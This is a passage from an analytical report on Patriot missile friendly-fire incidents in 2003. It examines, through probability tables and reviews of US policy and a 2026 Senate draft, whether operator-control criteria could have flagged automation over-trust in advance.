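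Hindsight may also have biased the investigators, as it may have biased the Army's proposed reprimand for the tactical director in 2003. They had months to assemble information that the captain had to find in minutes among contradictory messages. But they accepted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who endorsed the report, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

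A larger loss followed in 2026, but it may not have involved a ground-based system. On 2 March, US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three US fighters during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. The command did not specify what kind of weapon hit the aircraft. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* reported that, according to officials familiar with the first findings, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles. Neither account is an official finding on the cause. If the press reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the case has little bearing on crews who supervise an automated battery.

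### Whether more control reduces errors or moves them

The Defense Science Board and Hawley both wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. The comparison with Aegis suggests that more control would prevent some errors but not others.

| Case | People involved in the shot | What misled them | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Ship's captain and a team | A report that the aircraft was diving | A display that showed it climbing |
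| Tornado, 2003 | Two soldiers in an isolated van | A missile label and no IFF reply | Flight data and the return route |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Battalion command post and a battery crew | A false track that two batteries reported | Friendly aircraft in the area |
| Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Ship's captain and a team | A belief that IFF and Link 16 worked | Known faults in both systems |

More control helps most when the machine would otherwise act before anyone had decided, as in Echo Battery's accidental launch in 2003.

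It helps less when everyone believes the same wrong thing. The Gettysburg had far more people watching the sky than a Patriot van, but they shared a picture from which the IFF replies were missing. Suppose that each of five operators has an even chance of noticing that a missile label is wrong. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

If all five wrongly believe in half of such cases that the IFF is working, and so none of them notices, the chance that anyone notices falls to about 48 percent. Even a hundred operators could not raise it above 50 percent. This may partly explain why pairs of students in Skitka's simulator made as many errors as students working alone.

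Involving more people in the decision also creates new ways to fail. On the Vincennes, crew members gave the captain a wrong altitude, and in the Red Sea, people did not hear or did not act on calls to stop firing. A Patriot crew working alone cannot make that kind of mistake, but it has nobody to correct its errors. Giving the decision to a higher headquarters, as the Air Force did in 2003, makes it more likely that a real missile will arrive before the crew has permission to fire.

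The published figures cannot show whether Aegis crews make fewer mistakes overall than Patriot crews. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Counting the two shots at friendly jets, two of six engagements were wrong, a higher share than Patriot's two in 11. But the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. If Navy ships had fired once at each attack, two wrong shots would be about 1 percent of the total. Neither figure includes the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

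The crews that avoided a shootdown had specific information about the aircraft as well as control over firing. Alpha's officers had flight data and time to read it, and the captain of the Sides compared the aircraft's behavior with that of a fighter. The Gettysburg already had people with the authority to hold fire, but they needed to know that the ship's IFF was broken so that they would not count a missing reply against the jets.

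## Which tests of human judgment would have flagged Patriot before March 2003

Before the war, the US military had a test for human control of weapons such as Patriot, called "positive human control". Hawley complained that anyone sitting at the console satisfied it. Of seven more exact tests, three would have flagged at least some Patriot batteries, using only what the Army knew or could have observed by February 2003. A fourth would have flagged them only for ballistic missiles. The other three needed measurements that nobody had made, as far as the public record shows.

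### A person at the console

In 2017 Hawley traced the requirement for positive human control to Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces. He wrote that air defense systems had operated under this requirement for roughly 20 years and that nobody had ever clearly defined it. In his experience, it had little effect on how the Army developed or used those systems.

The law he cites is narrower than he describes. In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), the U.S. Congress barred federal agencies from supporting the development of command systems that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision". But the ban covers only "strategic defense in the boost or post-boost phase", meaning attacks on a long-range missile while its engines burn or soon afterward, as it releases its warheads. Congress was writing about the Strategic Defense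 Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Patriot shoots at aircraft and at short-range missiles near the end of their flight, so on its plain wording the law never applied to it. The same limit weakens Bode and Watts's use of the law.

Hawley's endnote quotes the law correctly but cites it as section 226 of Public Law 100-108 instead of section 224 of Public Law 100-180. The swapped digits look like a misprint and do not affect his argument, but the law's scope does. If Patriot units worked under positive human control, the requirement must have come from another rule or from custom. The only other rule he cites for it is a Pentagon policy from 2012.

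Even if the law had covered Patriot, it would have caught only one of the two errors. Pressing the engage button is an affirmative act, so the shot at the Tornado, as the official accounts describe it, would have complied. In automatic mode, an operator approves a shot by doing nothing, which is hard to call an affirmative act unless choosing automatic mode counts as the decision for every later launch. A strict reading of the law would therefore have prohibited the way Echo Battery's missiles launched on 2 April.

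### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon adopted its present test nine years after the war. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires designers to let commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The reissued policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed "shall be designed" to "will be designed" and kept the rest of that sentence.

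CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank that published Hawley's paper, called the phrase a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up an ambiguity. The phrase still lacked a clear definition three years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For an inspector, "appropriate" is no easier to measure than "positive".

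The policy's categories have a similar weakness. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over the choice of targets, even when the computer finds, identifies and ranks them. Patriot in semi-automatic mode would qualify because a person presses the button, even if that person could not recognize a wrong label. In automatic mode it would be an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense exempts such weapons from senior-level review if they defend occupied installations against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, which is much of what Patriot does.

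In *The End of the Loop*, a law journal article, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the degree of control people retain over a process matters, not where a person stands in relation to a decision. Patriot is a good example because its operators were in the right place to stop both shots but did not.

Other parts of the 2023 policy come closer to a usable test, and they also apply to exempt weapons. Designers must make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions. But the policy contains no pass marks, and it leaves senior officials to oversee the writing of testable requirements and minimum reliability standards.

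According to the Arms Control Association, a draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would require systems to give operators a way to step in and adequate monitoring data, and to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. Echo's battalion would have had trouble meeting the requirement for records because its electronic recorders were all broken. But a battery could meet all these requirements with a crew that could not tell whether the system had labeled a target correctly.

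### Seven criteria and the evidence for each

A ratification criterion is an observable test meant to tell whether an operator made a substantive decision or only ratified the machine's. To be useful, it needs a rule that an inspector could have applied in February 2003, and it should end in one of three verdicts: flag, no flag or no data. "No data" means that the Army was relying on something it had not measured, so it does not count as a pass. The cutoff date excludes what people learned from the war but allows facts that the Army already had, even if the public learned them only later.

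The simplest measure is how often operators reject what the machine proposes. An inspector would flag a system if its operators almost never rejected a proposal even though its testers knew it made mistakes. The Army had the means to count rejections. In 1994 Hawley mentioned a method for assessing Patriot operators' performance. He and two colleagues had proposed it in 1982, and other researchers had put it into practice by 1990. The testers of 1996 also planned to record operators' switch actions. But no rejection rate from before the war is public, so we can't tell whether this test would have flagged Patriot.

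A better measure is whether crews catch false tracks that an instructor has planted in a drill. The test needs a pass mark, and catching four out of five would be a reasonable start. Such drills fit Hawley's 2017 advice that operators become expert by practicing on "tough cases". But Hawley's team found no test of this kind from before the war, so this measure also has no data. The nearest thing to a result is the Raytheon employee's warning to soldiers not to shoot at a Navy jet, and those soldiers might have held fire anyway.

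Time is easier to judge. An inspector would flag a label if a check that could expose a mistake takes longer than the crew has. The Army practically conceded this for ballistic missiles in 1997, when it told officers to plan on automatic mode because operators would have so little time, so an inspector would have flagged that label. For anti-radiation missiles, no pre-war figures are public for the time a crew would have or the time a check would take, so we can't tell whether that label would have been flagged.

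The fourth criterion is to flag a battery if the only information its crew can consult before firing is what the computer has already used to label the target. When the computer labeled a target an anti-radiation missile, that information included the missing IFF reply and the flight path. A crew could still interpret the flight path better than the computer did, but only with outside knowledge, such as the return routes to a nearby airfield. An inspector who visited the isolated battery in Kuwait at the end of February would have flagged it, because it had neither its communications equipment nor the Mode 1 codes.

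The same rule would not flag a battery with working links, because its crew could ask the battalion for a second opinion. The rule would therefore have missed the F/A-18 shootdown. Echo's battalion offered a second opinion, but it came from another Patriot radar running similar software. A stricter inspector would have asked what kind of sensor supplied it.

The evidence is strongest on whether operators know how the machine fails. An inspector would flag a system if its testers had found an error that operators were never told about in training. Hawley found this with Patriot's misclassified tracks, so the test would have flagged the whole force. Crews could not easily have discovered the error themselves, because much of Patriot's decision logic was fixed in its software and "not apparent to operators", as Hawley had written in 1994.

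The sixth criterion flags a system if training rewards quick firing and gives no credit for waiting, because crews are unlikely to use their authority to hold fire if they expect trouble for it. Patriot crews had a "hold fire" command, but their training favored early engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley adds that success at drills and procedures became the practical measure of a crew's readiness. A crew that stopped to examine a track would presumably have looked slow. Anyone watching a training session in 2002 could have seen this, but the written descriptions all date from after the shootdowns. The criterion therefore flags Patriot, but on weaker evidence, and a pre-war grading sheet that gave credit for holding fire would reverse the result.

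The last criterion is whether operators and commanders know which action will fire a missile. An inspector would describe the current settings and ask them what would happen after each possible order. No one is known to have asked Patriot crews this before the war. The dangerous arrangement also did not exist yet, because commanders began keeping launchers on standby only after the loss of the Tornado. There is therefore no data for judging Patriot on this criterion in February 2003.

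Once the standby rule existed, it would have taken a minute to ask an officer what an order to ready the launchers does when the battery is in automatic mode. An answer that it only prepares them would have exposed the problem days before Lieutenant White's death. This criterion is therefore useful only if somebody applies it again after each change of procedure. The Department of Defense now requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests, but a local order about launcher status might not count as either.

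### A check by radio relay

The time criterion depends on details such as how a battery communicates. In the Tornado case, the isolated battery could reach its battalion only through a nearby battery that had voice and data links. Nobody has published how long relaying a question took, so the times below are guesses, one set for a well-practiced crew and one for a slow crew.

| Step | Practiced crew | Slow crew |
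|---|---|---|
| The officer reads the symbol and decides to ask | 3 seconds | 8 seconds |
| The officer calls the nearby battery and gets an answer | 4 | 10 |
| The officer describes the track's position and heading | 5 | 10 |
| The nearby battery repeats this to the battalion | 6 | 15 |
| The battalion compares the track with known flights | 8 | 40 |
| The answer returns through the nearby battery | 6 | 15 |
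| The officer decides | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 35 seconds | 105 seconds |

The British board found that the crew had one minute. With that much time, a practiced crew would have had its answer 25 seconds early and a slow crew 45 seconds late. Hawley wrote that the crew had less than ten seconds, in which case even the practiced officer would have been describing the track when time ran out.

Because the nearby battery had a data link, its screen may have shown the battalion's picture of the sky, and in that case its crew could have answered directly. Skipping the battalion would cut the totals to about 26 seconds, or 83 for a slow crew. Both times would still exceed the ten-second limit, and the slow crew's would still exceed the one-minute limit.

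A cautious inspector would use the slow crew's time, because a reliable check can't depend on everyone being quick. On that basis the relay fails under both estimates. It would pass only if the crew had a full minute and had practiced the call. An officer in Kuwait could have replaced these estimates with measurements by timing a few trial calls.

The other half of the comparison, the time available, follows from the threat:

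time before impact = distance at which the label appears ÷ speed of the missile

A missile traveling at 800 meters a second arrives in 60 seconds if it is 48 kilometers away when the computer labels it, and in ten seconds if it is 8 kilometers away. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the interceptor also needs time to reach its target. The Army knew the speeds of the missiles in its classification criteria and the range of its own radar, so it could have done this calculation for each type of missile.

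The crew could have checked the track by making a radio call, waiting, or opening its flight data. Even ten seconds might have been enough to open the data, though not to make sense of it without better training.

### What a zero rejection rate is worth

Suppose the Army had counted rejections and found that a crew approved every missile label in its last 50 drills. If all 50 labels were correct, a careful crew and a crew that approved labels without checking them would both have approved all 50, so the Army could not have told from the count which kind of crew this was.

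The count becomes informative only when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a careful crew catches 80 percent of false tracks, a careless crew catches 5 percent, and both approve every real missile. Before the drill, the inspector thinks the crew equally likely to be either kind. If the crew rejects nothing, the chance that it is careful is:

0.2ᵏ ÷ (0.2ᵏ + 0.95ᵏ)

where k is the number of false tracks in the drill.

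| False tracks in the drill | Careful crew rejects none | Careless crew rejects none | Chance that a crew with no rejections is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 90% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 86% | 0.9% |

An inspector learns far more about a crew's judgment from three tracks that the system has deliberately been made to misidentify than from 50 that it identifies correctly. The formula assumes that a crew judges each track independently, but a crew that has been fooled once may be more or less likely to be fooled again. Even so, adding a few deliberate misidentifications would have been the easiest way for the Army to improve its drills.

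A high rejection rate is no proof of judgment either. A crew that rejected half of all tracks at random would look independent while letting half of the real missiles through. Echo's crew, which had stopped believing its screen by the day after White's death, might have ignored a real missile too. A fairer score subtracts one rate from the other:

skill = share of false tracks rejected − share of real missiles rejected

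The score is the percentage of false tracks a crew rejects minus the percentage of real missiles it rejects. A crew that rejects 80 percent of false tracks and 5 percent of real missiles scores 75 points, while a crew that approves everything or rejects at random scores zero. To calculate this score, the Army would have needed drills with both kinds of track.

### The nine successful engagements

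Nine of the 11 engagements that Hawley counted destroyed real missiles. As far as anyone outside the Army can tell, those crews approved the computer's label much as the crews that shot down friendly aircraft did. A test that flags both the successes and the errors may seem useless.

The criteria of knowing the system's failure modes and being free to hold fire flag all 11 engagements, because both depended on training that the whole force shared. They therefore do not separate the friendly shootdowns from the successes, which made up 82 percent of the engagements. The time criterion does worse. It flags the ballistic missile label, which led to all nine successes and the F/A-18 shootdown, but gives no result for the label under which the Tornado was shot down and its crew killed.

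The information criterion separates the cases better. It flags the isolated battery in Kuwait but not batteries with working links, which had some chance of getting outside confirmation that a missile was real. The public accounts do not show what confirmation the nine successful crews had before they fired, or whether any of them were isolated too. If several were, the criterion would no longer separate the cases better.

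Only the test of which action makes the battery fire would have flagged the order on 2 April itself. The other tests flag reasons why everyone believed a missile was incoming, but an officer who doubted that could still have readied the launchers and set off the same shot. The criterion should also pass the successful launches, because a crew that expects its battery to fire automatically at a missile, and sees it do so, has understood the system.

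The tests of information and of knowledge of the firing action would therefore together flag both errors and, on the published evidence, none of the nine successes. This result deserves little weight, because there are only two errors and the outcomes were known before the tests were applied.

A flag on training or time means that the crew's approval adds little protection, so the computer's label must be reliable enough on its own. The objection also mistakes such a flag for a prediction that the next shot will be wrong. The nine successful crews may have been just as unable to catch a mistake by the computer, which made none in their engagements.

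How commanders should respond to a flag depends on the label Patriot gave the target. For ballistic missiles, the Army could reasonably have kept automatic mode while it measured how often the label was wrong. For anti-radiation missiles, the case for quick approval was much weaker, so a flag should have led commanders to narrow the criteria or require a second opinion. The Department of Defense now takes a similar approach, defining minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It specifies that this does not mean a weapon should never fire.

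### Hindsight, faulty equipment and ignored warnings

Anyone who has read the inquiries can write criteria to fit them, so the best protection is to find the same ideas in documents from before the war. Hawley's 1994 paper provides a basis for four of the seven criteria, the ones on rejection rates, time, failure modes and which action will fire a missile.

The criteria on planted false tracks, independent information and freedom to hold fire are based more on what investigators found after the shootdowns. The independent information criterion best separates the Tornado shootdown from the successful engagements, so it is also the most likely to seem more useful in hindsight than it would have seemed beforehand.

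Hawley recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation read his unpublished 1992 paper and said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. But the specialist already knew what had happened. A fairer trial would ask people who don't know which weapons later had accidents to score several systems on the seven criteria, using only old documents. Nobody has published such a trial, so although the verdicts show that the Army could have found these weaknesses in time, we don't know how many safe systems the same criteria would flag.

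A second objection is that the real fault lay in the identification equipment. The Ministry of Defence supports this for the Tornado, since a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the shot. Its published recommendations mostly cover the jet's IFF, airspace planning and liaison between headquarters, and none covers how a crew should check a label. But the recommendations may reflect what Britain had the power to change, because it could not rewrite the US Army's training.

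Repairing the equipment may well have been the better investment. Suppose, using invented figures, that IFF failures caused 90 of every 100 wrong anti-radiation labels, and that well-trained crews with enough time could catch half of all wrong labels. Working IFF alone would leave 10 mistakes, better crews alone would leave 50, and both together would leave 5.

But while the Pentagon left Mode 4 unrepaired, the crew was the backup, so an inspector had good reason to ask whether that backup worked. Better IFF would also have done less to protect the F/A-18 if the computer was following a false track.

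The hardest objection is that earlier warnings to the Army had changed nothing. In 1992 Hawley urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, and "got nowhere". He thinks the way the Pentagon buys weapons makes this likely. It leaves most of the serious evaluation until formal tests just before an approval date, when the design is almost finished and there is seldom time or money to reconsider it. Another memo about human judgment would probably have changed nothing either.

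A warning from a test is more likely to help if it reaches someone who can act on it without new software. In February 2003 a battalion commander could have warned crews that the computer sometimes mislabeled aircraft, sent the isolated battery its Mode 1 codes and the return routes by voice, and had its crew practice the call to the nearby battery. None of this required a decision in Washington, but the commander had to know about the test results, and there is no evidence that anyone had passed them on.

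The 2026 Senate draft has the same difficulty. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon asked Congress that same year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

### Verdicts on the seven criteria

No published source applies this full set of criteria to Patriot. The last column shows which verdicts are this report's analysis and which rest on a source's finding.

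| Criterion | Evidence by February 2003 | Verdict | Error it bears on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators sometimes reject the machine's proposals | No public rejection rate | No data | Both | Original analysis |
| Crews catch false tracks planted in drills | No known test | No data | Both | Original analysis; Hawley found that nobody had tested the assumption |
| The time allowed exceeds the time a check takes | The Army's 1997 advice to plan on automatic mode against ballistic missiles | Flag for ballistic missiles; no data for anti-radiation missiles | F/A-18 | Original analysis |
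| Crews have information independent of the label | An isolated battery without Mode 1 codes; other batteries had links | Flag for the isolated battery; no flag for linked ones | Tornado | Original analysis; the British board faulted the isolation and the missing codes |
| Operators know how the machine fails | Tests showed wrong labels, and training left them out | Flag | Both | Hawley's finding |
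| Holding fire is an accepted choice | Training in early engagement, which observers described only later | Flag, on weaker evidence | Both | Original analysis; the British board faulted the firing doctrine |
| Operators know which action will fire | No known test; the standby rule did not exist yet | No data | F/A-18 | Original analysis |
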